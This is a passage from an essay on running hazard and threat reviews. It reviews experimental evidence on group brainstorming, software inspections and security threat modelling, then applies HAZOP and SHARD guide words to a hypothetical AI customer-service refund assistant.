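A simpler experiment would give groups the instruction and leave them to follow it without a trained leader. Some groups would probably ignore it, since Dawes says people tend to propose solutions as soon as they face a problem. The experimenter would then measure the effect of giving the instruction, which may be much smaller than the effect of following it.

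A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose that 50 groups receive the instruction and ten follow it. Of the groups that follow it, 70 per cent find the good solution, compared with 40 per cent of the others:

(10 × 0.70 + 40 × 0.40) ÷ 50 = 23 ÷ 50 = 46 per cent

Without the instruction, 20 of the 50 groups would have succeeded. Following it raised a group's chances by 30 percentage points, but because only ten groups followed it, the experimenter sees just three extra successes, which could easily be luck. Comparing those ten groups with the other 40 could also mislead, because groups disciplined enough to follow an instruction might have done better even without it.

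A weak result of this kind would be evidence against simply telling people to delay solutions, but it would leave the principle itself largely untested. If a company only prints "no solutions yet" at the top of an agenda, its teams may start discussing solutions anyway. Dawes led his groups in person, Fagan had a moderator in the room, and Maier thought leaders could learn to organise a discussion through training. A review team using the rule probably needs someone with the authority and practice to interrupt people.

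### Why people list fewer ideas when they talk

Maier's groups were looking for one good answer, while a hazard review needs a long list. Brainstorming experiments are a closer match because they count the different ideas people produce. Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed that the average person can think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. In 1958 Taylor, Berry and Block tested this by giving people 12 minutes to brainstorm, either in groups of four or alone. They pooled the lists of four people who had worked alone, counting duplicates once, and found nearly twice as many ideas as a talking group produced.

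Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, tabulated 22 experiments comparing people brainstorming in groups with people brainstorming alone. People working alone produced more ideas in 18 of them, and there was no difference in the other four, all of which used pairs. Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments to find out why groups produced less. Group members might leave the work to others, keep quiet for fear of criticism, or lose ideas because only one person can speak at a time, which is known as production blocking.

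Their first experiment tested whether people in groups leave the work to others. They asked 48 German school students to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign guest workers. When the students expected to be assessed individually, the talking groups averaged 32 ideas in 15 minutes, and the pooled lists of students working alone averaged 84. When they expected only a joint assessment, the averages fell to 24 and 65. Individual assessment helped, but the talking groups still produced fewer than half as many ideas as the students working alone. About 9 per cent of the talking groups' ideas met the standard for a good idea, compared with about 13 per cent of those on the pooled lists, so the groups did not make up for having fewer ideas by having better ones.

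Fear of judgement also reduced the number of ideas. In the second experiment, 36 psychology students worked alone. Those who believed that judges were listening behind a one-way mirror, or that fellow students would later watch a video of them, averaged about 26 ideas per topic, against 47 for those who expected no such audience. This is relevant to safety teams whose senior managers sit in on reviews. But fear of judgement didn't explain why groups did worse than individuals. When Diehl and Stroebe introduced the same threat into both group and individual sessions in a third experiment, the groups averaged 36 to 40 ideas, while the pooled lists from people working alone averaged 66 to 78.

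The fourth experiment tested production blocking directly. Sixty psychology students spent 15 minutes on ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. Some sat together and talked, while others sat in separate rooms with a microphone and a panel of four lights. Each person had a light that came on when they spoke. In two conditions, the students could speak only when all the lights were off, as if waiting for a gap in a conversation. In a third, they could ignore the lights.

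| How each set of four people worked | Average number of different ideas |
|---|---|
| Together in one room | 56 |
| In separate rooms, taking turns and hearing the others | 38 |
| In separate rooms, taking turns without hearing the others | 46 |
| In separate rooms, speaking at any time | 103 |
| Alone, with no lights | 106 |

Having to wait for a turn cut the number of ideas by about half, even when people could not hear each other. Each condition had only three sets of four people, so the averages are imprecise, but the difference between waiting and not waiting was statistically significant. Osten (1992), in *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking on the Performance of Brainstorming*, found a similar result with 171 psychology students in groups of three. Groups with less blocking produced significantly more ideas, and outside evaluation did no significant harm.

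Diehl and Stroebe are less sure why waiting to speak hurts groups so much. Talk filled only 73 per cent of the session in the ordinary groups, so the cause wasn't simply a shortage of time. They suggest that people can keep only a few ideas in mind, so they stop developing new ones until they have had a chance to speak. People in groups may also feel less obliged to fill a silence. Diehl and Stroebe cite an earlier study in which three-person groups did better when each member wrote down their own ideas instead of dictating them to a recorder. A HAZOP normally has a secretary who keeps the only record, so its members may lose ideas in the same way.

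Production blocking is a reason to keep all discussions short, including those about fixes. If two engineers spend five minutes debating a fix, such as a refund limit, everyone else has to hold on to any hazards they have thought of. The same happens if the engineers debate how likely a hazard is or tell a long story about the last time it occurred, so banning solutions alone won't keep people from having to wait.

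Brainstorming about unemployment also differs from hazard identification in ways that probably favour working alone. The students had similar backgrounds, so they had little specialised knowledge to exchange, and nobody had to check whether an idea was correct. They also had no guide words to prompt them. In a hazard review, an operator's description of a sticking valve may be what the process engineer needs to recognise a dangerous sequence. The experiments provide little reason to think such exchanges are common, but the students had little opportunity for them.

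### Whether inspection meetings find more defects

Software inspections are closer to hazard reviews, because experienced people examine a real design or program and researchers count what they find. Reviewers usually read the material separately, then meet to combine and discuss their findings. Porter, Siy and Votta (1995), in *A Review of Software Inspections*, discuss studies of what the meeting adds. Votta asked developers at AT&T what made inspections effective, and 79 per cent mentioned synergy, meaning that people working together find defects that none of them would find alone.

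Researchers measure this with the meeting gain rate:

meeting gain rate = defects first found in the meeting ÷ all defects found in the inspection

In 13 design inspections at AT&T, Votta found that reviewers discovered about 5 per cent of the defects during the meeting, a share known as the gain rate, and had found the rest while preparing. A column in Communications of the ACM, citing a presentation Votta made in 1991, gives the rate as 8 per cent. A later study of more than 100 code inspections, also at AT&T, found an average gain rate of 33 per cent. Many of those meetings found no new defects, but the rate reached 80 per cent in a few.

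Even a high gain rate doesn't show that reviewers need to meet. They may have read the code less carefully because they knew there would be a meeting, or they might have found the same defects by reading for another hour. Porter and other researchers tested this in 1995 with 21 graduate students, who inspected software specifications by three methods. In one, the students read the specification only to become familiar with it, then looked for defects in a meeting. In another, they looked for defects alone and then met. In the third, they looked for defects alone twice, without meeting.

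The students who never met found the most defects in total, and they found more new defects in the second phase than the students who spent that phase in a meeting. With so few students, the result could easily have come out differently, and Porter and colleagues say that other researchers need to repeat the experiment. But according to the column in Communications of the ACM, a later comparison that Porter and Johnson reported in 1997 found meetings "neither more effective nor less effective" than inspections by individuals working alone.

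Meetings can also lose defects. In an experiment with 48 graduate students in teams of three, researchers counted the defects that one reader had noticed but the team never recorded at its meeting. These losses offset the gains, so the meetings produced no net improvement. Porter and colleagues list several problems with meetings, including that people follow the majority or don't raise an issue because it might sound stupid. Either could have kept a student from mentioning a real defect.

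Meetings may still be worth holding for other purposes, such as letting less experienced reviewers learn from people who know the system and giving a project a natural milestone. But arranging them takes a lot of time. One release of AT&T's telephone-switching software needed about 1,500 inspections, each with four or more participants, and Porter and colleagues estimate that inspections added ten weeks to a 60-week schedule. Votta suggested that the author could instead see each reviewer separately, which he calculated would always take less effort than a meeting with up to 20 reviewers.

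### Fixing defects between inspections

The AT&T study of more than 100 code inspections also directly compared finding all the defects first with fixing them along the way. Eleven experienced developers reviewed the code for a new compiler. Some pieces of code had two inspections by different people. In some cases, both sets of reviewers examined the same version, and the code's author repaired all the defects afterwards. In others, the author repaired the defects from the first inspection before the second began.

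Porter and colleagues report that repairing defects between inspections made no difference to effectiveness, but it made the whole process significantly longer because the second set of reviewers had to wait for the author. It was reasonable to expect repairing first to help, since reviewers may see new defects more easily once the known ones are gone, and they can't waste time reporting the old ones again.

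The study provides evidence about how to arrange the stages of a project. It doesn't test whether discussing fixes in a meeting distracts people from finding problems, because the code's author made the repairs alone between sessions. The reviewers never spent meeting time on repairs or became attached to a remedy. The researchers also had to estimate effectiveness, since nobody knew how many defects the code contained, and a study of this size could have missed a modest difference.

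None of the experiments described here compared how many hazards teams found when they postponed fixes with how many they found when they discussed fixes item by item. The inspection studies come closest, because they count problems in a technical design. Their results suggest that a proper test would need a system with planted or already known hazards, and the same number of person-hours for both sets of teams. The researchers would have to check recordings to see whether the find-first teams postponed their fixes, because teams that ignored the rule could hide any effect it had. They should also collect each person's notes as well as the final worksheet, to tell whether a team had failed to notice a hazard or had noticed it and dropped it.

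### Listing hazards alone before the meeting

The experiments give better support for a different change to the usual session, having people write down hazards separately before they discuss them. Diehl and Stroebe recommend this for brainstorming, and using the group session to discuss and evaluate the ideas. The column in Communications of the ACM reaches a similar conclusion about inspections. It cites two researchers who found that a single inspector catches only 26 or 33 per cent of errors, and it suggests using two or three inspectors and holding any meeting only to report what they found.

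Four people reviewing the refund assistant could each spend 30 minutes alone with the table of messages, writing down every hazard they can think of. This takes two hours of staff time, the same as a 30-minute meeting of all four, but they don't have to wait for a turn and can't start a debate about refund limits. A person working alone can still start designing a fix, so the form could have a separate column for a one-line suggestion, which the team would ignore until later.

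At this stage, the organiser should ask people to find hazards. If the organiser only asks them to "read the documents before Tuesday", they may leave the search to the meeting, as the students did in the first of the three inspection methods. Giving people different things to look for may also help. In the experiment with 48 graduate students, some readers received a procedure for finding one particular class of defect. Their teams found more defects than teams whose members all used a general checklist or no set method. The specialised readers were better at finding the defects assigned to them and no worse at finding the others. For the refund assistant, one person might look for refunds that go to the wrong customer, and another for messages that arrive late or never arrive.

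People working separately won't find every hazard that takes two people's knowledge to spot. The programmer and the customer-service worker could each write a thorough list without connecting the refund tool's missing total to the customers who keep complaining. They could make that connection in a meeting, or by reading everyone's combined list and then working alone again. With reading, nobody has to wait for a turn to speak, but people can't question one another as easily.

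The team also needs to avoid losing entries from the lists when it meets. A leader who reads out the combined list and asks "Are we all happy with these?" makes it easy for the majority to drop something that only one person understands. It would be safer to keep every entry until somebody gives a reason for removing it, and to record that reason. The student teams' notes contained real defects that never reached the final record, and hazards can be lost in the same way.

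## What people do in real review meetings

Several researchers have recorded software and security reviewers at work, some under a rule against designing fixes and some without one. The recordings show how often reviewers turn to fixes and what they use them for. It's much harder to tell from the recordings whether this habit makes reviewers miss problems, because the researchers mostly didn't know how many problems there were to find.

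### Reviewers with instructions only to note defects

*Changing our view on design evaluation meetings methodology*, by D'Astous, Détienne and colleagues, describes videotaped reviews from a project in which four software engineers worked full time to build a business simulator. Whenever one of them finished a detailed design, all four had to meet and accept it before anyone wrote the code. The designer sent the document round a day or so beforehand. The meetings lasted between 30 minutes and two hours, and the engineers were told to note defects but not work out how to correct them, much as Fagan prescribed at IBM.

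The researchers recorded 15 meetings and analysed seven. They chose two from the start of the project, three from the middle and two from the end, according to a companion paper, d'Astous, Robillard and colleagues' *Quantitative Measurements of the Influence of Participant Roles during Peer Review Meetings*. A typist transcribed the videos, and a coder divided the transcripts into "moves", each one person's contribution on one subject. The coder labelled each move by speaker, subject and activity, such as evaluating or justifying the design, giving information about it or developing a new idea. Two people coded one meeting separately to check the scheme. Their agreement was good (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce), and one researcher then coded the rest.

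Of the moves that directly concerned a part of the design, 41 per cent helped people understand the design, 38 per cent evaluated or justified it, and 21 per cent developed an alternative. Evaluation alone made up 26 per cent, so the engineers developed alternatives nearly as often as they evaluated the design they had met to review.

If time divided the same way as moves, a two-hour meeting would include about 25 minutes on alternatives, not far below the 35 minutes in the made-up session described earlier. It would also include about 49 minutes of people explaining the design to one another. D'Astous and colleagues think an explicit phase for explaining the design at the start might save time. A team that wants more time for finding problems may gain more from a clear explanation than from a ban on fixes.

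### What the alternatives were for

D'Astous and colleagues also tested which kinds of move tended to follow which. A criticism and an alternative often came together, in either order. The researchers concluded that the engineers mostly used alternatives as arguments. A reviewer who disliked part of the design would show what was wrong with it by describing a better alternative.

The same thing could easily happen in a review of the refund assistant. Suppose a reviewer objects that the refund tool receives only an order number and an amount, and the programmer asks what's wrong with that. The reviewer answers, "If you also sent it the total already refunded, it could refuse to pay out more than the price." This answer is a proposed fix, but it's also the shortest explanation of the problem, so a leader who cut the reviewer off would lose the explanation too.

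Hazard reviewers may need this kind of argument less often than design reviewers do. D'Astous and colleagues point out that there is usually no definite test of whether a design is correct, only better and worse designs, so someone who calls a design poor has to compare it with an alternative. A reviewer can point out a hazard without making that comparison. If a customer can collect the same refund twice, that's a problem even if nobody in the room can think of a better system.

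Sometimes the engineers went beyond using an alternative as an argument and began reviewing it as a design, even though it wasn't in the document. Of the replies to earlier comments, 34 per cent concerned alternatives that somebody had already proposed, and in most of those the engineers were evaluating, justifying or accepting the new idea.

Some of the fixes were probably trivial. In the companion paper, d'Astous and colleagues separate comments on a document's form, such as its naming and layout, from comments on its technical content. Almost 70 per cent of the comments on form were evaluations or new proposals, and the document's author made only 15 per cent of them. The researchers think most were small corrections that needed no discussion. Fagan's exception for obvious solutions might have covered these. The researchers suggest separate reviews for form, for understanding the design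 and for its content.

D'Astous and colleagues call the rule that reviewers shouldn't develop alternatives "an untenable principle," but their evidence doesn't support quite so strong a claim. The author of each document also ran the meeting and kept the list of defects, whereas Fagan put a moderator in charge. An author whose work has just been criticized has good reason to discuss alternatives, and in these meetings he was also responsible for stopping that discussion. The study shows that four engineers on one project broke the rule when nobody else was there to enforce it. It doesn't show that breaking the rule helped, because the researchers didn't compare the number of defects found in meetings with more and less talk of alternatives.

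### Two meetings without design work

Two earlier studies reported no design activity in review meetings, and D'Astous and colleagues offer a reason for each. In 1991 Karsenty studied a meeting where designers checked a plan for a database with their clients. The designers identified new requirements but didn't look for solutions, probably because the clients were present and the designers could look for them later among themselves. In 1987 Letovsky and colleagues studied a code inspection. The team had already settled the design, and the reviewers were reading individual lines of code, so they had little opportunity to propose a different one.

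Both explanations are guesses, since neither study compared meetings with and without clients, or reviews of code with reviews of designs. The second explanation also shows that the findings depend on what counts as a fix. The people in the code inspection revised the code but not the design, so a researcher counting fixes of any kind would have found some.

Karsenty's meeting is the more encouraging of the two for using the find-first rule. It suggests that people can put off solutions when they have a reason to and know that another meeting will deal with them, which is another reason to book a separate session for solutions in advance. Inviting a client or a senior manager might also discourage talk of fixes, but the brainstorming experiments suggest that it might discourage people from mentioning hazards too.

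### Security experts working alone

The engineers in these meetings were reviewing one another's work. For *There are rabbit holes I want to go down*, Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024) instead interviewed 12 security experts one at a time. The experts worked for or with medical-device manufacturers, and most had a decade or more of experience. Each reviewed two of three invented devices: an insulin pump linked to a glucose monitor, a surgical robot and a DNA sequencer. They saw diagrams of each system and thought aloud for up to 30 minutes about what could go wrong and what to do about it. The interviewers didn't tell them which method to use.

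The experts covered the same general questions as the published methods, but in no fixed order. Some began with a threat, some with a property they wanted to protect, such as confidentiality, and some with possible harm to a patient. Several began with a mitigation. One looked at the insulin pump and immediately suggested hardware limits on the dose, because of earlier work on similar implants. Another saw that the sequencer was connected to a hospital's analysis server, and started by suggesting that the server go on a separate part of the network.

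Their routes through the systems varied just as much:

| How the expert moved through the system | Reviews, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| One component after another | 6 |
| One pair of connected components after another | 1 |
| Following a use of the device from start to finish | 6 |
| A mixture, or no clear order | 11 |

Half of the experts changed their approach between the first device and the second. All of them said they worked in this ad hoc way in their jobs. Verreydt and colleagues' Dutch interviewees had described their work similarly.

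Sometimes a mitigation helped an expert search for hazards. Several experts thought of a threat or a mitigation for one component, then paused to look for other places in the system where it would apply. For the refund assistant, someone who thinks of checking the customer's identity before a refund might then ask where else the assistant doesn't check who is typing, and notice that the order lookup tool shows anyone with an order number what the customer bought. A reviewer filling in a worksheet row by row would eventually reach the lookup tool, but might not think to ask that question there.

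Other results are less reassuring. All 12 experts suggested controls on what each user is allowed to do, but only five mentioned the main threat these controls address, that an attacker gains powers meant for somebody else. Thompson and colleagues counted only threats people stated explicitly, and they suggest that the other seven may have had this one in mind. That's plausible, since an experienced person may go straight to the remedy for a familiar problem. But the record would then list a control without its threat, and a colleague reading it later couldn't judge whether the control was strong enough. The colleague also couldn't tell whether the expert had considered the threat or was just recommending the usual precautions.

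Only two of the experts considered harm to many patients at once, which the US Food and Drug Administration asks manufacturers to analyse. One of them pointed out that an attacker who got into the manufacturer's cloud storage could manipulate the data of every insulin pump user. When the experts came to the question of whether they had done a good enough job, they considered which risks would remain and who would have to deal with them, such as the hospital or the maker of the patient's phone. None of them looked for gaps in their own list of threats.

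Thompson and colleagues didn't measure how complete anyone's list was, and they say their findings don't assess how well the process works. They still argue that threat modelling needs to be free-flowing, and that their results are evidence against the assumption that an ad hoc review is ineffective. The results show that experts prefer to work this way, but they don't establish whether it is effective. The case for its effectiveness rests on the experts' own reasons and on psychological research about creativity. The interviewers also asked for threats and mitigations together, which may have encouraged people to alternate between them. Nobody in the study had to find all the threats first, so we can't tell how the same people would have done if they had to.

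### Teams buying defences in a game

*So if Mr Blue Head here clicks the link* (Shreeve, Hallett and colleagues, 2020) describes a tabletop game about protecting an industrial system, played by twelve teams, four of them made up of security experts. According to Thompson and colleagues' summary, several participants considered which defences to use before considering the risks, or kept switching between the two.

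The game, Decisions & Disruptions, gives a team four rounds to protect a small hydroelectric company. Each round, the team gets $100,000 in game money to spend on defenses such as firewalls, antivirus software, cameras and staff training. It can also buy information. A threat assessment describes likely attackers and their methods, and an asset audit reveals weaknesses in the company's equipment. After each round, the game master tells the team which attacks succeeded.

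A game about buying defences naturally leads people to think about defences first. *The best laid plans or lack thereof* (Shreeve, Hallett and colleagues, 2021), a later study of the same game, analysed 208 games with 948 players, using versions that a national organisation had adapted for training. It also drew on usable recordings of eight teams, all made up of security experts. Only one of these eight teams used any systematic form of threat modelling. The others relied largely on gut instinct and familiar products, and often ignored the threat information the game gave them.

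Teams' purchases look a little better across the full set of games. In the newer version, which 133 teams played, teams on average bought a firewall for the power plant in round 1.3, the threat assessment in round 1.5 and the asset audit in round 2.1. So most teams paid to learn about threats early, but they generally bought the plant's firewall before the audit of its weaknesses.

Buying a firewall out of habit may not have been a mistake. In the game, any team without one at the plant by the end of the first round is attacked, so a team that bought one out of habit did better than a team that spent the round studying the problem. Basic protections are often worth having before anyone has finished an analysis, but it becomes a problem if the team then stops looking for hazards. Shreeve and colleagues report that players tended not to question their earlier decisions, and that some carried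 on with their plans after an attack as if they had learned nothing new from it.

Unlike the interviews, the game has a score. Between 28 and 31 per cent of teams went bust, depending on the version, and security experts did no better than managers, board members or anyone else. But the score measures how well a team spent its money against attacks the game's designers had chosen. A team could list every weakness in the company and still lose by buying the wrong defences, or win through a few lucky purchases. The researchers also didn't compare the scores of teams that considered risks first with those of teams that started from defences.

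### Ranking threats before or after finding them

*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) describes two case studies that compared two orders of work and counted the results, although the orders differed in when teams ranked threats, not when they fixed them. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues observed two teams of security and vehicle experts at an automotive company as each analysed a system that lets truck drivers update their vehicle's software from a phone.

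One team used STRIDE, a Microsoft method named after six categories of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The team drew a diagram of the system, went through it one element at a time looking for threats in the relevant categories, and ranked them at the end. The other team used a variant called eSTRIDE. That team first decided which assets mattered most and why, then followed those assets through the system from source to destination, skipping categories that didn't threaten any high-priority asset.

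Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues repeated the comparison at a second company, which develops and tests self-driving systems. They reported both cases in a longer version of the paper with the same main title. The participants at the second company knew their own system well but had little background in security. The researchers checked each reported threat and gave it a priority themselves, consulting the companies about unclear cases.

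| Team | Correct threats | High priority | Medium priority | Low priority | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, listing all threats first | 12 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 h 50 min |
| Experts, choosing priorities first | 13 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 5 h 10 min |
| Novices, listing all threats first | 40 | 6 | 22 | 12 | 7 h |
| Novices, choosing priorities first | 32 | 15 | 10 | 7 | 5 h 45 min |

The teams that chose priorities first found at least twice as many high-priority threats. They didn't find these threats any sooner, because they spent much of their time deciding what mattered. The expert team spent two hours and 20 minutes adding this information to its diagram.

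The two expert teams had only six threats in common, and the two novice teams had 14. Combining the lists gives 19 different threats at the first company and 58 at the second. No team found more than about 70 per cent of its company's combined list, and its share of all the threats may have been lower, since both teams may have missed some.

In the first case, the priority-first team missed six threats that the other team found, two of medium priority and four of low. It missed three because its method skipped that part of the search, and three because it decided that an attack wasn't feasible. The list-first team missed four high-priority threats even though its method covered every element in the diagram. Where it missed one of them, it wrote, "Repudiation is not a problem." The systematic method ensured that the team looked at each part of the system, but not that it thought hard about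 what it saw.

The number of correct threats also depended on how the researchers scored the reports. The list-first expert team wrote down 27 threats, but the researchers excluded 15 because the team hadn't described a realistic attack or a specific weakness. For one entry, the team wrote little more than that the phone could be hacked. The scoring standard is reasonable for a finished threat model but harsh for a first list, where a vague entry can remind somebody to investigate. At least one excluded entry matched a high-priority threat that the other team had described properly. Counting every entry would give the list-first team 27 threats against the other team's 13.

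These are small studies, with one team for each method at each company. The priority-first expert team had four members and the list-first expert team had three, and the list-first team's domain expert arrived half an hour late on the last day. Tuma and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the teams may have affected the results, that some of the researchers had invented eSTRIDE, and that people using it may have tried harder because it was new. Besides changing the order, the priority-first method gave teams a more detailed diagram and a different path through the system, and either could have helped.

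Still, the result suggests that listing everything first does not always keep a team from missing important things, and that a team with limited time should know what it most wants to protect before it starts. For the refund assistant, the team might agree that money and customers' personal details matter most. It would then need a separate pass for whatever it had left out, because its priorities could be wrong. When the novices who listed all threats first ranked them, only 32 per cent of their rankings matched the researchers'.

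### Bad habit or useful method?

People who favour the find-first rule can treat all this as lapses by reviewers who like solving problems and do it whenever nobody stops them. This view has some support from the small corrections to documents, the familiar products in the game, the experts who named a control but not the threat, and Maier's results on early solutions. On this reading, a firm moderator would help, and the fact that professionals break the rule is not an argument against it.

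The other possibility is that reviewers need to think about remedies to understand a design. The engineers who used alternatives to explain their criticisms fit this reading, as do the experts who followed a mitigation to other parts of the system. So does the amount of time the engineers spent working out what the design was. If this is right, a strict ban would make people worse at seeing problems, or at least worse at explaining them to colleagues.

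We can't tell from the experts' seniority which of these readings is right. Experience improves judgement when people find out about their mistakes, but reviewers seldom learn which hazards they missed. A device may not be attacked for years, and by then the reviewer may have moved to another company. An expert could therefore be very good at recognising familiar threats without realising that a particular way of working misses others.

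Both readings may be partly right, because the same behaviour affects colleagues differently in different settings. An expert working alone can think about a fix for five minutes and come back with two new threats without making anyone wait. If the same expert does this aloud in a meeting, six colleagues have to stop and listen. It is therefore reasonable to let people work in any order while they prepare their own lists, and to be stricter about the order once they meet. None of the researchers tested that arrangement, but it fits their observations and the brainstorming experiments better than a ban on thinking about fixes would.

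How much a fix disrupts the review also depends on how long people discuss it. The figures from D'Astous and colleagues don't show how much of the 21 per cent was quick remarks, like the one about the refund total, and how much was longer design work.

Recordings can show whether people follow a rule, how much they talk about fixes, and what they were discussing just before a new problem came up. The last of these could take the argument further than existing work has. A coder could mark whether each hazard in a transcript first came up during a discussion of a fix or during the ordinary search, then compare the number of new hazards per minute in each. The rough test described earlier puts the break-even point at about five new hazards from every six discussions of fixes. If the recordings showed only one or two, those discussions would be hard to defend as a way of finding hazards, whereas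 ten would count against the rule. Either way, the team would still need another way to estimate what it had missed altogether.

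## HAZOP and failure mode analysis applied to software and AI

HAZOP and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) set out in advance what a team will examine, so the team asks about every part of a system, whether or not anyone is worried about it. Many reviewers instead choose what to examine as they go, as the security experts looking at the insulin pump did. Engineers developed HAZOP and FMEA for physical equipment, so a team using them on software has to decide what takes the place of a pipe or a pump. For an AI model, the team also has to decide what the model is supposed to do.

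### HAZOP step by step

Suppose a team is examining the line that fills a solvent tank. It starts by writing down the design intent, such as "solvent flows from the road tanker into the tank at 20 cubic metres an hour until the tank is 80 per cent full". Then it picks a parameter, such as flow, level or temperature, and combines it with a guide word. Haugen and Rausand write this as a formula:

guide word + parameter → deviation

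The guide word "no" and the parameter "flow" give the deviation "no flow", and "more" and "level" give the overfull tank. For each believable deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and which safeguards already exist. Haugen and Rausand suggest starting with the causes that could have the worst consequences. The secretary records the answers, and the team takes the next guide word. After the last guide word, the team moves to the next parameter, and after the last parameter, to the next node.

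| Guide word | Meaning | On the filling line |
|---|---|---|
| No | None of the intent happens | No solvent flows |
| More | A quantity is too high | The solvent flows too fast |
| Less | A quantity is too low | The solvent only trickles in |
| As well as | Something extra happens | Water enters with the solvent |
| Part of | Only some of the intent happens | The solvent arrives without its stabiliser |
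| Reverse | The opposite happens | Solvent flows back into the tanker |
| Other than | Something else happens instead | The tanker delivers acid |

The team should also consider each node in different operating modes, including start-up, emergency shutdown and reduced output, because a line that is safe in normal operation may be dangerous on the first day after maintenance.

Haugen and Rausand note that a HAZOP has the most influence on a design when it is done early, but the team needs a fairly complete design to examine. The usual compromise is to do it as a final check on the detailed design. By then the designers have less freedom to change things, which may be one reason HAZOP teams favour adding an alarm over rethinking the process.

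### What takes the place of a pipe

A team reviewing software can treat a message, a piece of stored data, a state or a function call as a node, since each has an intent. For example, a message should carry certain contents to a certain place, and a program in the state "waiting for payment" should leave that state when the payment arrives. The team can then apply guide words to the node's attributes, such as a message's amount, destination or time of arrival, instead of to flow rate or temperature.

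Timing matters more in software than in a plant that runs steadily for months. Haugen and Rausand list additional guide words for timing, including "early" and "late" for events at the wrong time, and "before" and "after" for steps in the wrong order. A program can cause harm by sending a correct message before another message that should have come first.

HAZOP can also be applied to procedures. Rausand describes breaking an operation into steps, stating the intention of each, and applying the guide words to those intentions. This suits software that follows a sequence, such as a refund process, which is a procedure as well as a set of messages.

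Engineers have adapted HAZOP to computers. The process industry introduced the computer HAZOP, often called CHAZOP, to examine a plant's control system separately. A CHAZOP team asks, for example, what happens if a controller loses power or a sensor's signal freezes at its last value. In the 1990s the UK Ministry of Defence issued Defence Standard 00-58, on HAZOP studies of systems containing programmable electronics. Under that standard, a team works from a representation of the design, such as a data-flow or state-transition diagram, and agrees how to interpret each guide word for each attribute. The book *System Safety: HAZOP and Software HAZOP* (1999), by Felix Redmill, Morris Chudleigh and James Catmur, describes the approach in full.

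SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), developed by researchers at the University of York, uses a shorter list of guide words than HAZOP: omission, commission, early, late and value. A review team follows data from one function to the next and asks whether it could fail to arrive, arrive when it shouldn't, arrive too early or too late, or be wrong. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies SHARD to a robot that assists with breast scans. The analysts extended "value", which originally covered only incorrect data, to include physical output, so that it would also prompt them to consider the robot pressing too hard.

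That change was sensible, but the method did not include a rule for making it. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), which applies guide words to standard software diagrams, acknowledges that there is no systematic way to adapt the words to a new field, so the result depends on the expertise of whoever adapts them. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) reports a similar problem with automated vehicles, because the standard has no guide words for specific driving tasks. A list that hasn't been adapted well can make a search look thorough while leaving out a whole type of failure.

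### Guide words applied to a refund request

In the refund assistant, the most obvious node to examine is the message the language model sends to the controller to run the refund tool, which contains an order number and an amount. The shop might state the node's intent like this: "When our policy entitles a customer to a refund, the model looks up the order, then requests one refund for that order and for the amount due."

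Nine guide words produce the following worksheet. It has no column for fixes.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | The model doesn't request a refund that is due | It tells the customer "your refund is on its way" without using the tool | The customer waits for money that nobody has sent | Daily log shows the promise but no refund |
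| More | The amount is too high | The customer returned one item of three, and the model refunds the whole order | The shop loses money | Refund policy in the model's instructions; daily log |
| Less | The amount is too low | The model leaves out a delivery charge that the shop should repay | The customer gets too little | Refund policy; daily log; the customer may complain |
| As well as | The model sends a second request for the same refund | The first confirmation never reached the controller | The customer gets the money twice | Order lookup lists earlier refunds, if the model checks again |
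| Part of | The request has an order number but no amount | The model leaves the field empty | Unknown: the tool might return an error or refund the full price | Unknown |
| Other than | The request names somebody else's order | The customer mistypes the number, or uses another person's on purpose | The shop refunds an order that nobody returned | Daily log |
| Early | The request goes out before the goods come back | The customer says the parcel is in the post | The customer may keep both the goods and the money | Refund policy, if it covers this |
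| Late | The request goes out weeks after the customer first complained | The model missed the first complaint, so the customer had to come back | The customer's bank has already returned the money, and the shop pays again | None known |
| Before | The request goes out before the order lookup | The model accepts a price that the customer typed | The refund may exceed what the customer paid | Daily log |

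Some rows would occur to almost anyone. "Late" is less obvious, but customers can also recover money through their banks, so a slow refund may be more than poor service. "Part of" led to a question that perhaps nobody in the room could answer. In Haugen and Rausand's flow chart, a team that isn't sure whether there is a hazard asks for more information and carries on. "Reverse" suggests a refund of minus £40, and the programmer should check whether the tool would charge the customer, even if the team might laugh at the idea.

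Haugen and Rausand distinguish safeguards that detect a deviation, compensate for it, prevent it, stop it from escalating or relieve the system of it. Before discussing any fixes, the team can see from the last column that the shop's design relies mostly on detection, through a log that the supervisor sees after the money has gone. Its main preventive safeguard is the page of instructions, which works only if the model follows it.

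All this takes time. The assistant has twelve kinds of message. If the team examined two attributes of each with nine guide words, at three minutes a combination, it would need almost 11 hours:

12 × 2 × 9 × 3 minutes = 648 minutes

That is six two-hour sessions. *HAZOP–UML* warns of this "combinatorial explosion". Teams usually skip combinations that seem to make no sense, but they have to be careful, since they might have skipped "a negative refund" for that reason.

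### Where to record the fixes

The usual HAZOP worksheet would add columns for the action required and the person responsible, and a SHARD worksheet ends with one for a justification or a design recommendation. A team following the find-first rule could hide those columns until it has examined every node. Meanwhile the secretary could keep a separate sheet:

| Hazard | Question or suggestion | Who will look into it |
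|---|---|---|
| Part of: no amount | What does the refund tool do with an empty field? | Programmer |
| Before: refund requested before the lookup | The controller could look up the order itself and check the amount | Programmer and supervisor |
| Late: the bank has already repaid the customer | None yet | Payments manager |

The empty suggestion for the late refund is useful because it keeps a hazard on the record even though nobody knows what to do about it.

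The complete worksheet also makes it easier to compare fixes. If the team had stopped at "more", it might have settled on a £50 limit. With all nine rows in view, somebody may notice that a check by the controller would stop many excessive refunds, as well as refunds the model requests before looking up the order. They might also notice that the check could fail for a repeated refund, because the order record may not show that the shop has already paid if the first confirmation went missing.

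### FMEA and the risk priority number

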